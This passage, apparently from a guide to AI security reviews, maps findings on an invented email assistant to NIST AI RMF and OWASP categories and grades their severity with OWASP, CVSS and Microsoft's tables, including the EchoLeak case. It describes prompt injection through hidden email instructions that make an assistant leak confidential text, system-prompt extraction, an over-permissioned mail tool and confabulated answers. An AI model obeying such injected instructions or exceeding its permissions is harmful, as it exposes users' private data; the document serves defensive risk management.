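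None of these transfers the risk. The company could buy insurance against a leak, but that would compensate the company without protecting the customer whose confidential text got out. NIST lists acceptance as an option and does not rank the options, so the company could accept F1 as it stands and still satisfy MANAGE 1.3, although someone with the authority would have to make and record that decision.

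Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risks to end users and downstream acquirers (anyone who obtains the system from it) so that they know which risks remain. For the invented assistant, the company should warn employees that a hidden instruction in a message may still influence a summary, and tell them to read an outgoing message before confirming it.

NIST defines residual risk in MANAGE 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", but earlier in the framework it uses an international definition, the risk remaining after treatment. The difference matters for F1 because, once the confirmation step is in place, someone could describe F1 as mitigated and leave it out of the sum, even though some users will confirm without reading. The international definition is safer because it keeps that remaining risk in the record. Treating residual risk as a sum is still helpful, because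 the company then has to consider its findings together when one makes another worse, as F2 does with F1.

None of these subcategories includes a severity scale, a maximum number of findings or a score that permits release. If the invented company bars release while a critical finding is open, it can't claim that NIST requires that rule. Two companies with the same six findings could follow all seven subcategories and still make different decisions about whether to release.

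A single pass mark would be hard to defend in a framework that covers both medical devices and shopping chatbots. But without one, customers learn little about a product's risk from the claim that it follows the framework. They would learn more from the company's risk tolerance and its list of residual risks.

### When work should stop

NIST says that if a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent and significant negative impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks.

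Most findings in a security review are less extreme. F1 has not harmed anyone, because the invented assistant has no users yet. The manager could argue that harm will be imminent on the day of release, since anyone with an email account could try the attack. A colleague could reply that nobody has shown interest in attacking the company. The passage doesn't settle the argument, so a company that wants findings like F1 to block a release needs its own rule.

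In one respect, NIST's advice goes further than a release gate, which keeps a version from users but lets developers continue working. NIST would have development stop as well. A complete halt would make little sense for F1, because the developers have to change the software to fix it. It would make more sense for a system that is dangerous even inside the laboratory.

The organisation can start again once it can manage the risks sufficiently, even if it can't eliminate them. NIST considers it counterproductive to try to remove all risk, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort takes resources away from the most serious risks. A company that waited for the risk of prompt injection to reach zero would never release its assistant.

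An organisation can stop a system already in use only if it has prepared a way to do so. Under MANAGE 2.4, it sets up mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and makes people responsible for using them. MANAGE 4.1 adds a plan for monitoring and incident response after deployment. The developers of the invented assistant could build a separate switch for the mail tool. With that switch, if someone used the attack in F1 after release, the company could turn off sending within minutes while employees continued to search their files.

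### The Generative AI Profile

AI RMF 1.0 is meant for AI systems in general. A profile applies a framework to a particular technology or setting. On 26 July 2024, NIST released a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) helps organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them.

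*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, a third-party summary, names the profile's twelve risks. Three concern content that a model may produce: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene or degrading content. Confabulation is false output stated with confidence, as in F5. Information integrity concerns the reliability of the information that people share and rely on, while information security concerns attacks. Human-AI configuration covers how people work with a system, including trusting it too much. Value chain and component integration covers parts from other suppliers, such as the library in F6. The remaining four are data privacy, intellectual property, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

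A security team would not normally test for all of these. The reviewers of the invented assistant have no finding on harmful bias or intellectual property, probably because nobody looked. The company needs to have people who know how to assess those risks do so before it says its review covers the Generative AI Profile. NIST expects organisations to match its proposed actions to their own goals and priorities, so the company still has to set its own limits.

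### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a separate guide to cybersecurity risk, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, and is writing a profile that applies it to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, cover securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The invented assistant falls mainly under the first. The draft's tables follow the six CSF functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, they give each CSF subcategory a proposed priority from 1 to 3. These priorities help an organisation plan its security work and are not severities for individual findings. Megas and colleagues do not intend the profile to replace existing frameworks, so a company could use it alongside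 the AI RMF. NIST published the profile, also known as NIST IR 8596, as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to follow with an initial public draft in 2026, but there was no sign of one by early December.

### The state of the revision in December 2026

AI RMF 1.0 still appeared to be the current version in early December 2026. In August, the web page with NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) carried a notice that a revised version was in progress, but NIST does not seem to have announced its release since. According to the same page, one reason for the revision is that the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

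Those removals alone would not change the seven subcategories that matter most for a release, because none of them mentions these subjects. The removals would affect GOVERN 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. F5 would still be a finding, because the company can treat a made-up leave figure as a failure under MEASURE 2.5, which requires the system to be valid and reliable. NIST may revise more than the plan requires.

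Some websites already refer to a version 2.0 of the framework, and *NIST AI RMF*, an integration guide for developers, refers to a version 1.1. NIST's own pages list neither. Under NIST's numbering system, version 1.1 would be a minor revision and version 2.0 a major one. NIST also planned to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. A company should write "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023" in its review records so that later readers know which version the reviewers used.

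A revised framework could also appear under an unfamiliar name. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as MeriTalk explains, and NIST has begun to do the same. In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as an "SI Report". The draft focuses on attacks against agents and has a comment period until 18 December. It is not clear whether the revised AI RMF will also use the new term, so a search for it may need to include both "AI" and "SI".

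## How do the OWASP categories and the NIST framework fit together?

The OWASP list categorises the ways an application can fail, and the NIST framework describes how an organisation manages risk. A company needs both, because identifying a type of failure doesn't determine how much of it to tolerate, and a well-run risk process can miss a failure nobody thought to look for.

If the company behind the invented assistant used only the OWASP list, its testers would probably find F1, the hidden instruction in an email, and would know the usual controls. But the list can't set the company's risk tolerance or give anyone authority over the release.

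With only the NIST framework, the company would have a written risk tolerance, a named person to make the decision and a security evaluation under MEASURE 2.7. But that subcategory doesn't mention instructions hidden in emails, so a tester could check the passwords and encryption, document the results properly and never discover F1.

Agentic AI Secured's *NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001 vs the OWASP LLM Top 10*, an unofficial guide, calls the documents "layers, not alternatives". It advises a company to set up its risk programme with NIST's framework or a similar standard, list its models and tools, match each to the relevant OWASP risks, and assign a named, testable control to each risk. The order is sensible, but a company may have to return to an earlier step after testing. F5, the made-up leave figure, showed that the company had no limit for wrong answers, so the manager had to revisit the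 risk tolerance.

### The two official links

Companies often have to translate between the documents. The invented company's testers file their findings under OWASP categories, while a customer may ask about the AI RMF in a questionnaire. OWASP publishes two mappings that help with this. One is Appendix A of the 2026 list, and the other is a separate crosswalk, a table that links one framework's entries to another's.

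In the 2025 edition, each category had its own links to other frameworks. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix that maps all ten categories to nine frameworks. Two are NIST's AI RMF and Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains three others: ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems; ATT&CK, a similar one for computer systems in general; and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. The remaining three are OWASP's agentic list, its list of data security risks and its AIVSS scoring system.

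OWASP tied each mapping in the appendix to a stated version of the other framework. Invicti welcomes this because the references stay fixed when a framework changes. But when NIST releases its revised AI RMF, the appendix will still point to the version OWASP used, and somebody will have to check whether each subcategory kept its number and meaning.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. OWASP intends it to help organisations find controls for a risk, look for gaps in their coverage and turn its guidance into a security or compliance programme.

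Some of the 51 vulnerabilities probably describe the same problem. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide, compares three OWASP lists and finds that some entries overlap because the same underlying vulnerability appears differently in a simple chatbot and in an agent. F1, for example, falls under both the LLM list and the agentic list, so the company would count it twice if it treated each matching entry as a separate risk.

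Appendix A is the natural starting point for a finding filed under a 2026 category, because both belong to the same edition. The crosswalk is more useful when a customer asks about a framework that the appendix leaves out, such as the EU AI Act.

The edition also matters because an earlier release of the crosswalk, version 2.0.0 of OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, uses the 2025 numbers for the LLM list. F2, the mail account with access to every mailbox, belongs to Excessive Agency, which is LLM03 in the 2026 list. A developer who looked up LLM03 in the earlier release would find controls for Supply Chain instead, and might spend a week checking model files without fixing the account's permissions.

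### How far to trust a mapping

A crosswalk of 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks has 1,275 possible pairs, and each pair can involve several controls. OWASP's crosswalk page doesn't indicate which mappings an expert has reviewed, so a company should not assume from OWASP's name that someone has checked every row.

The earlier release includes a script that checks the mapping files for sections, links and counts. Such a script can find a missing heading, but it can't determine whether a control would help with a vulnerability. Even the counts need care, because the release's description gives the number of frameworks as 17 in one place and 20 in another, then lists 23 mappings for the LLM Top 10.

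A company might also ask a language model to produce the mapping. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that the mapping can look well formed but cite categories that don't exist. A reader is likely to miss these in a spot check, but a simple program can catch them by comparing each row with the full list of subcategories. For example, it would reject a row citing MANAGE 1.5, because MANAGE 1 in the AI RMF ends at MANAGE 1.4.

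That program would accept a row that linked the leave figure in F5 to MEASURE 2.7, because MEASURE 2.7 exists, even though it concerns security. To catch such errors, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends comparing the model's mapping with one derived by a different method and investigating any differences. Appendix A could be used for that comparison. The crosswalk would be a weaker check on the appendix, because both come from the same OWASP project and may share mistakes.

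The company can have one named person check only the rows for its own findings against the original documents, rather than all 1,275 pairs, and record the date and the versions used. For six findings and two NIST documents, this would probably take an afternoon.

### A mapping for three findings

The table shows how the reviewers of the invented assistant might map F1, F2 and F5. The matches are based on the definitions in the OWASP and NIST documents, not copied from Appendix A, which may list other subcategories.

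| Finding (invented) | OWASP category | Closest risk in AI 600-1 | Closest test in the AI RMF | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hidden instruction in an email | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Information security | MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | Which attacks to try, and how many may succeed |
| F2, access to every mailbox | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Information security | MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | Which permissions the mail account needs |
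| F5, made-up leave figure | LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Confabulation | MEASURE 2.5, validity and reliability | Which questions to ask, and how many wrong answers to allow |

F1 and F2 have the same NIST entries even though they need different repairs. If the company recorded only the NIST references, an engineer reading them later could not tell which problem the testers had found. The finding record should therefore include both the OWASP category and the NIST reference.

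F2 also shows why the reviewers should map each finding and not just its category. Excessive Agency includes excessive autonomy, and a finding about that might fit better under human-AI configuration, the AI 600-1 risk concerning how people work with a system. A crosswalk with one row for the whole category doesn't distinguish between the findings within it.

### F1 through the four NIST functions

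NIST doesn't prescribe particular documents, so the record titles below are the invented company's own.

The work on F1 begins under Govern, before anyone has tested the assistant. The company writes a release policy that lets only the chief operating officer approve a release outside the risk limits. This applies GOVERN 2.3, on leadership's responsibility for AI risks. The OWASP list is of little help here because none of its categories covers who has authority in a company.

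Under Map, the company produces a system description and a risk tolerance statement. The description records that the assistant reads mail from strangers and can send mail. The OWASP entry on prompt injection explains why this combination is dangerous, which an engineer might otherwise miss. The tolerance statement, which MAP 1.5 calls for, sets the limit at 1 successful extraction in 100 attempts.

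The testers then write a test report under Measure. It identifies the version they tested, the emails they used and the result, which for F1 was far over the limit. The attack scenarios in the OWASP list can help them write the emails. They create the finding record for F1 from the report. They should also keep the full report, because it lists the failed attacks and the untested categories, which the finding records do not include.

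The Manage function produces three records. The treatment plan, under MANAGE 1.3, describes the confirmation step for outgoing mail, names the engineer who will build it, and later includes the retest result. A residual risk notice, under MANAGE 1.4, lists for employees what the confirmation step can't prevent. The release decision, under MANAGE 1.1, records who approved or refused the release and on what evidence.

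If the company releases the assistant, it also needs the monitoring and incident plan described in MANAGE 4.1. For F1, the plan would specify who watches the mail tool's log and who may switch the tool off.

These records are useful only if they refer to the same thing, so the release decision should cite the retest, and the retest should name the version that the company is about to release. For example, a developer might change the mail tool after the retest so that it no longer asks for confirmation when the user replies to an existing message. Each record would still be accurate as of its date, but the release decision would rest on a test of different software.

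### Where the fit is close and where it is loose

For F5, the closest match between the frameworks is OWASP's Misinformation and NIST's confabulation, because the assistant confidently stated a false figure. The definitions differ slightly, since Respan describes OWASP's category as including incomplete and misleading output. If the assistant had correctly said that an employee can carry five days of leave into the next year, but left out that those days expire in March, the answer could count as Misinformation without containing anything made up.

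F5 is about an answer the assistant invented for one employee, so it does not fit information integrity in NIST's profile, which concerns the information people share. Someone matching the frameworks by title might choose that risk after searching the profile for "misinformation".

An older finding may need a different NIST match. OWASP's 2023 edition called the Misinformation category Overreliance. According to Respan, OWASP changed the title to move attention from the user's behaviour to the output. A 2023 finding that employees never checked the assistant's answers is closer to NIST's human-AI configuration risk, which includes trusting a system too much.

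CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary entry from a compliance software vendor, claims that both OWASP lists "map cleanly" into the AI RMF. The claim is fair if it means that the framework has something relevant to every OWASP category, but misleading if readers expect each category to match a single framework entry. F1 alone involved GOVERN 2.3, MAP 1.5, MEASURE 2.7, and MANAGE 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 4.1.

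Most of those seven would apply to any finding. MANAGE 1.3, for example, applies to F4, the runaway task, as much as to F1, because the company has to plan a response to both. A crosswalk that listed all seven under Prompt Injection would be accurate, but it would give much the same list for nearly every category. A crosswalk that listed only MEASURE 2.7 would be easier to use, but a reader might conclude that NIST asks only for a test. Two careful people could choose differently, so a disagreement between two mappings doesn't always mean that one is wrong.

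The NIST documents also cover harmful bias, intellectual property and environmental impacts, which have no category in the OWASP list. Bias is the clearest case. A manager might ask the invented assistant to rank the job applications in her mailbox, and it might consistently place people with foreign names lower. There is no attacker, no confidential text has leaked, and every fact in the summaries may be true. To detect the pattern, someone would have to compare how the assistant ranks similar applications under different names. A reviewer could try to file the problem under Misinformation because the ranking is misleading, but the controls for that category, such as checking a claim against an authoritative source, would not reveal the pattern.

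The Top 10 has this gap, but not everything OWASP publishes does. Respan reports that OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide covers fairness, reliability and privacy as well as security, so a team that wants to test for bias could start there. A team that works only from the Top 10 will finish with no finding on bias, and a crosswalk can't fix this because it starts from the same ten categories.

### Why a filled-in crosswalk doesn't show that a control works

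A row in a crosswalk lists a control as relevant to a vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether the company has built the control or whether the control stops the attack.

With the earlier release of the crosswalk, OWASP offers a web page where users select the frameworks they implement and see their gaps, in a promised 60 seconds. The selection records only what a company says it follows, so if someone at the invented company selected the AI RMF, the page could show a control for prompt injection even though the attack in F1 still succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts.

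The same release includes a script that writes a gap assessment for each framework. In the published instructions, the user gives the script a framework name and a file format, but no information about any particular AI system. Two companies that ran those commands would get the same assessment, even if one had fixed F1 and the other had never tested for it. The assessment could still be a good list of work to do, but it would be poor evidence in a release review.

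OWASP lets users of the web page upload results from testing tools as evidence, and the release contains attack tests that they can run themselves. One group, which tries to inject instructions, has a threshold of 5%, apparently the highest share of attacks that may succeed. If so, a result of 3% would meet OWASP's threshold but fail the invented company's limit of 1%. The company should use its own limit because its management agreed to bear that amount of risk.

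For F1, the crosswalk might correctly list user confirmation as a control. The mail tool's code would show whether the developers had built it. Only a retest could show whether it prevented the leak, and the tester would also have to try routes that bypass the mail tool, such as image URLs. An auditor who sees "covered" next to prompt injection should therefore ask for the retest report and check that it names the version awaiting release.

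## How is the severity of a finding graded?

The reviewers of the invented assistant have recorded six findings and matched them to the OWASP and NIST frameworks, but they have not yet graded the severity of any. They need a written grading method, because grades based on personal impressions would vary from one engineer to another.

Reviewers could estimate likelihood and harm and combine the two, as in OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology. They could instead score the technical properties of the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), or look the flaw up in an existing severity table, such as the one Microsoft publishes for AI systems. These methods can give the same finding different grades, so the record should name the method next to the grade.

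### Likelihood and impact in the OWASP method

OWASP wrote the Risk Rating Methodology for application security in general. It defines risk as likelihood times impact, although the reviewer never multiplies them. The reviewer scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 by choosing among described options, then averages the scores. Four factors concern the potential attackers and four concern the weakness. If several groups could attack, OWASP advises reviewers to assume the worst one.

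For F1, the hidden instruction in an email, the worst group is anyone with an email account.

| Likelihood factor | Answer for F1 (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill level of the attackers | Some technical skills | 3 |
| Motive | Possible reward | 4 |
| Opportunity | No access or resources required | 9 |
| Size of the group | Anonymous internet users | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Easy | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Easy | 5 |
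| Awareness of the weakness | Public knowledge | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Logged without review | 8 |
| **Average** | 54 ÷ 8 | **6.75** |

An average below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 to 9 is high, so the likelihood of F1 is high.

The skill factor rates how capable the attackers are, not how much skill the attack needs, so attackers with no technical skills score 1 and experienced penetration testers score 9. OWASP's page opens with a disclaimer about years of debate over this factor and refers readers to more established methods, including a NIST guide to risk assessment. The debate doesn't change F1's likelihood rating, since any skill score from 1 to 9 gives an average between 6.5 and 7.5. Detection matters more, because if the company's software detected the attack as it happened, that factor would score 1, the average would fall to about 5.9, and the likelihood would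 be medium.

Impact has four technical factors and four business factors. OWASP considers business impact more important and tells reviewers to use it whenever they have good information about it, and to use technical impact otherwise. The scores below use the earlier estimate that an attack on all 500 employees would extract private text from about 150 of them. The employees' inboxes hold contracts and customers' personal details.

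| Impact factor | Answer for F1 (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Extensive critical data disclosed | 7 |
| Loss of integrity | Minimal, slightly corrupt data | 1 |
| Loss of availability | Minimal interruption of secondary services | 1 |
| Loss of accountability | Attacker possibly traceable | 7 |
| **Technical average** | 16 ÷ 4 | **4.0** |
| Financial damage | Significant effect on annual profit | 7 |
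| Reputation damage | Loss of goodwill | 5 |
| Non-compliance | High-profile violation | 7 |
| Privacy violation | Thousands of people | 7 |
| **Business average** | 26 ÷ 4 | **6.5** |

The reviewer then finds the severity in a matrix.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
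| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

F1 is critical because its likelihood and business impact are both high. If the reviewers had known nothing about the business and used the technical impact average, F1 would have been rated high. In OWASP's worked example, business impact lowers the severity instead. The technical impact of 7.25 would make it high, but the business impact of 2.25 makes it low.

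Averaging the technical impact factors understates data theft, which matters for an assistant that reads mail. Suppose an anonymous attacker steals every message in the company but damages nothing. Confidentiality and accountability score 9 each, integrity and availability score 1 each, and the average is 5, which is medium. Data theft alone can therefore never reach high technical impact. A team that relies on the technical factors could not grade any leak as critical unless it changed the weights, which OWASP allows.

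The business average has a different weakness, because one opinion can decide the grade. The listed options for financial damage jump from 3, a minor effect on annual profit, to 7, a significant one. If the finance director thought the effect on profit would be minor, the business average would fall from 6.5 to 5.5 and F1 would be graded high. The reviewers should therefore record every score, so that anyone who disagrees with the grade can find the score they dispute.

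OWASP warns that these estimates are quite uncertain. It encourages organisations to add factors, rewrite the options and adjust the scores until the results match the judgment of a team of experts. That should make the grades more useful inside the company but harder to compare with other companies' grades. None of the standard factors covers how often an attack on a language model succeeds or how freely an agent can act, which OWASP's separate AIVSS project addresses.

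### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US nonprofit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns and manages the system. Version 4.0 has four groups of metrics, and each metric is a question with a fixed set of answers.

The base metrics describe the flaw itself. Some cover whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what conditions the target must meet, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to take part. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists six others that cover the harm, because the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and again for any other system the attack affects.

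The threat metrics add what is known about actual exploitation, and the environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems. The supplemental metrics record further information without changing the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification gives unfilled threat and environmental metrics the values that assume the highest severity, so a score from the base metrics alone is a worst case.

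The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lists scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) devotes a section to the point that a base score measures severity, not risk. The guide introduces labels that show which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B means base metrics only, T adds threat metrics, and E adds environmental metrics, so CVSS-BTE is the most complete. A record that gives only "9.8" doesn't show whether the score takes the affected system into account.

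Many organisations use CVSS more broadly than FIRST recommends. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who score flaws with version 3.1. Of these, 56% used CVSS in their risk assessments and 59% used it to decide what to fix first, but only 55% used either of the optional scores that version 3.1 offers for threats and local conditions.

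F6, for example, is a library with a published flaw. The flaw has a published base score of 9.8, and whoever assigned it had never seen the invented assistant. The score describes how bad the flaw could be in software that uses the library, not whether the assistant ever runs the faulty part. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* is for organisations that receive a base score from somebody else and have to adapt it to their own systems.

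CVSS works well for F6, which is an ordinary software flaw, but badly for F5. The made-up leave figure in F5 involves no attacker, so questions about the attacker's privileges have no sensible answer.

### Microsoft's table for AI systems

A reviewer can grade a finding without scoring it by using a written severity table. The organisation decides in advance what grade each type of flaw and effect gets, and the reviewer finds the row that fits. Microsoft publishes such a table for its AI products, with grades of Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, from highest to lowest.

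| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Microsoft's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user | Critical with no user interaction; Important with some |
| Input perturbation | Do the same by altering a valid input so that the model gets it wrong | Critical with no user interaction; Important with some |
| Model theft | Copy the model's design or weights by querying it | Critical if these are confidential; Important if general; Low if public |
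| Training data reconstruction | Recover individual training records | Important if confidential; Moderate if general; Low if public |
| Attribute inference | Work out sensitive details of a training record | Important if confidential; Moderate if general; Low if public |
| Membership inference | Work out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate if confidential; otherwise Low |
| Property inference | Work out sensitive facts about the training data as a whole | Moderate if confidential; otherwise Low |
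| Input extraction | Recover what other users typed | Important if confidential; otherwise Low |

Microsoft treats the rows as guidelines and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for mail and documents, show how the grades work. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes one that required no user interaction. Microsoft graded it Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3. A later flaw required user interaction, and Microsoft graded it Important, with a score of 7.1 (STAR Labs, 2026). Microsoft considered exploitation "less likely" for both, so the grades differed because of what the attacks required and could do.

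F1 could fit either of the two prompt injection grades. The victim clicks on nothing and never has to open the attacker's email, which suggests Critical. But the attack starts only when the victim asks for a summary of the inbox, and a strict reader could call that interaction and choose Important. A company that adopts a table like this one should state in writing whether such a request counts as interaction. It would be reasonable not to count it, since people ask a mail assistant for summaries every day.

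The AI table doesn't cover findings F2 to F5. It has no row for excessive permissions like those in F2, or for a runaway bill like the one in F4. Microsoft doesn't consider the extraction of a system prompt to be a vulnerability, so F3 would get no grade. It also doesn't grade the severity of harmful content, and decides only whether a report of it is in scope for investigation. Its category for false information requires an intent to deceive, which F5 lacks.

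Some of these gaps are deliberate. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), which announced the original table, explains that the table supplements the company's existing general severity rules, called the "bug bar". Those rules cover the theft of a model's weights from a badly configured storage account, which is ordinary information disclosure, and attacks that slow the model down, which are ordinary denial of service. F6 would also belong under the general rules.

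The table has changed since then. The 2023 announcement included poisoning of the model or its training data and listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability. The current table has no poisoning rows and explicitly excludes system prompts. A finding like F3 could therefore have had a Microsoft grade in 2023 and none today. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it was not changing its bug bar for now, even though researchers were finding flaws faster.

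Other tables set different thresholds. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, grades prompt injection from Low to High, so F1 could not be critical there. A table makes grading quick and fairly predictable within one organisation, but the grades still depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the rows.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely resembles F1. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw.) A carefully worded email could make Copilot disclose data from its context to an outsider. The Hacker News reported in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) that the victim did not have to do anything.

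According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the exposed data could have included chat histories and documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and customers did not need to act. Neither account reports evidence that anyone exploited it.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) and the NVD scored it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page on a vulnerability tracking site, shows that Microsoft supplied its answers to the scoring questions on 11 June 2025 and the NVD added its own on 10 July.

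Microsoft and the NVD both used CVSS version 3.1 and agreed on six of its eight base metrics. Both judged that the attack worked over a network, was not complex, needed no privileges or user interaction, and caused a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of availability. They disagreed on integrity, where Microsoft saw a low loss and the NVD saw none. They also disagreed on scope, which Microsoft scored as changed and the NVD as unchanged. A changed scope means that the flaw in one component affected resources outside that component's security boundary.

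CVSS version 3.1 adds an exploitability score to an impact score, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope has changed, and rounds up to one decimal place.

- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

The NVD's score would have been 8.2 if it had changed only its answer on integrity, and 8.6 if it had changed only its answer on scope. Both scores are in the high band, so EchoLeak is critical only if the scorer agrees with Microsoft on both questions.

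Either answer on scope is defensible. The mail and documents that Copilot exposed belong to other services, which suggests that the damage crossed a boundary. But Copilot already had permission to read them, so one could say that the damage stayed inside Copilot's own area. Version 4.0 drops the scope question and has the scorer rate the harm to other systems directly. This is more concrete, but the scorer still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

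The disagreement can affect a company that sees only one of the scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows only the 9.3. GCVE's data labels the NVD's score "primary" and Microsoft's "secondary", so a program that reads only primary scores would record EchoLeak as high severity. A company that blocks releases over critical flaws could therefore block or allow the same release depending on which feed it uses. It should choose its source of scores beforehand and have a rule for when sources disagree, such as taking the higher score, which is the cautious choice.

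EchoLeak also illustrates FIRST's distinction between severity and risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Microsoft gave EchoLeak and CVE-2025-59252 the same base score, but their EPSS estimates differ. GCVE listed about 7% for EchoLeak in November 2026, and STAR Labs' record for CVE-2025-59252 lists about 0.5%.

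### Whether graders agree

A survey that Wunder and colleagues conducted in the winter of 2020/21 suggests that people scoring the same flaw often disagree. The participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, and half rated themselves as advanced or expert users of version 3.1. Each scored four of eight real flaws from written descriptions. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, three metrics that experienced users had told them caused arguments.

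Scope produced the worst results. One participant said that asking ten people about it would give you "10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined scope, about 60% of participants rated it "unchanged" and about 40% "changed". According to FIRST's published examples, the correct answer was "changed" for two of the flaws and "unchanged" for the other three. Because the split was nearly the same for all five, the answers seem to have had very little to do with the flaw.

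Respondents disagreed about whether stored cross-site scripting requires user interaction. In this attack, an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in the browser of everyone who visits. Only 58% answered that it requires interaction, which is how FIRST scores it in its examples, because the victim has to visit the page. F1 raises the same difficulty, because the victim only has to ask for a summary. Under FIRST's reasoning that request would probably count as interaction, although Microsoft and the NVD both answered "none" for EchoLeak. CVSS 4.0 may help a little, because it replaces the yes-or-no question with a choice of none, passive or active.

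Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (about 43%) had changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. The participants had not become stricter or more lenient as a group, so the changes look more like noise than learning.

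Experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement over a typical flaw, because the researchers deliberately chose contested metrics. But contested cases can't explain all the disagreement. The researchers also summarise a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people graded mostly randomly chosen flaws with an older version of CVSS, and 38% of the evaluations differed in severity from the NVD's. The 2023 survey included no flaws in language models. Agreement on those could well be worse, since graders have fewer official examples to follow.

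Wunder and colleagues also tested two "security deficiencies", which help an attacker but do no damage by themselves. In one, a web server reveals which software version it runs. Most participants graded this medium, while 9% gave it no severity. One participant, scoring a deficiency, chose a false answer about the attack vector to bring the result down to low. F3 is a similar case. A team that hasn't decided how to grade such findings will probably pick a grade first and then look for answers that produce it.

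Most survey participants still found CVSS useful, so the results are a reason not to abandon grading but to distrust a grade from one person working alone, particularly near the edge of a band. For the invented assistant, two reviewers could grade each finding separately and compare their answers factor by factor. When they disagree, they should record how they settled it so that the next reviewer treats the same question the same way.

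### The grades of the six findings

The invented company grades findings as critical, high, medium or low. Its reviewers use the OWASP matrix for weaknesses in the assistant itself. For flaws in third-party software, they use the published CVSS score because it is available immediately and customers can check it.

The reviewers calculated every number for F1. For F2, F4 and F5 they estimated the bands directly, which OWASP allows when nobody needs to defend the exact figures. F5 would have been hard to score numerically anyway, because half of the likelihood factors describe an attacker.

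| Finding (invented) | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F1, hidden instruction in an email | Critical | Anyone with an email account can attempt it, and success exposes confidential text from many employees. |
| F2, access to every mailbox | High | The harm would reach the whole company, but an attacker first needs some way to control the mail tool. |
| F3, recited system prompt | Low | The prompt contains no secrets, and the employees who can extract it gain almost nothing. |
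| F4, no cap on a runaway task | Medium | A runaway task is plausible and the bill could be unpleasant, but the company can stop the task and no data leaves. |
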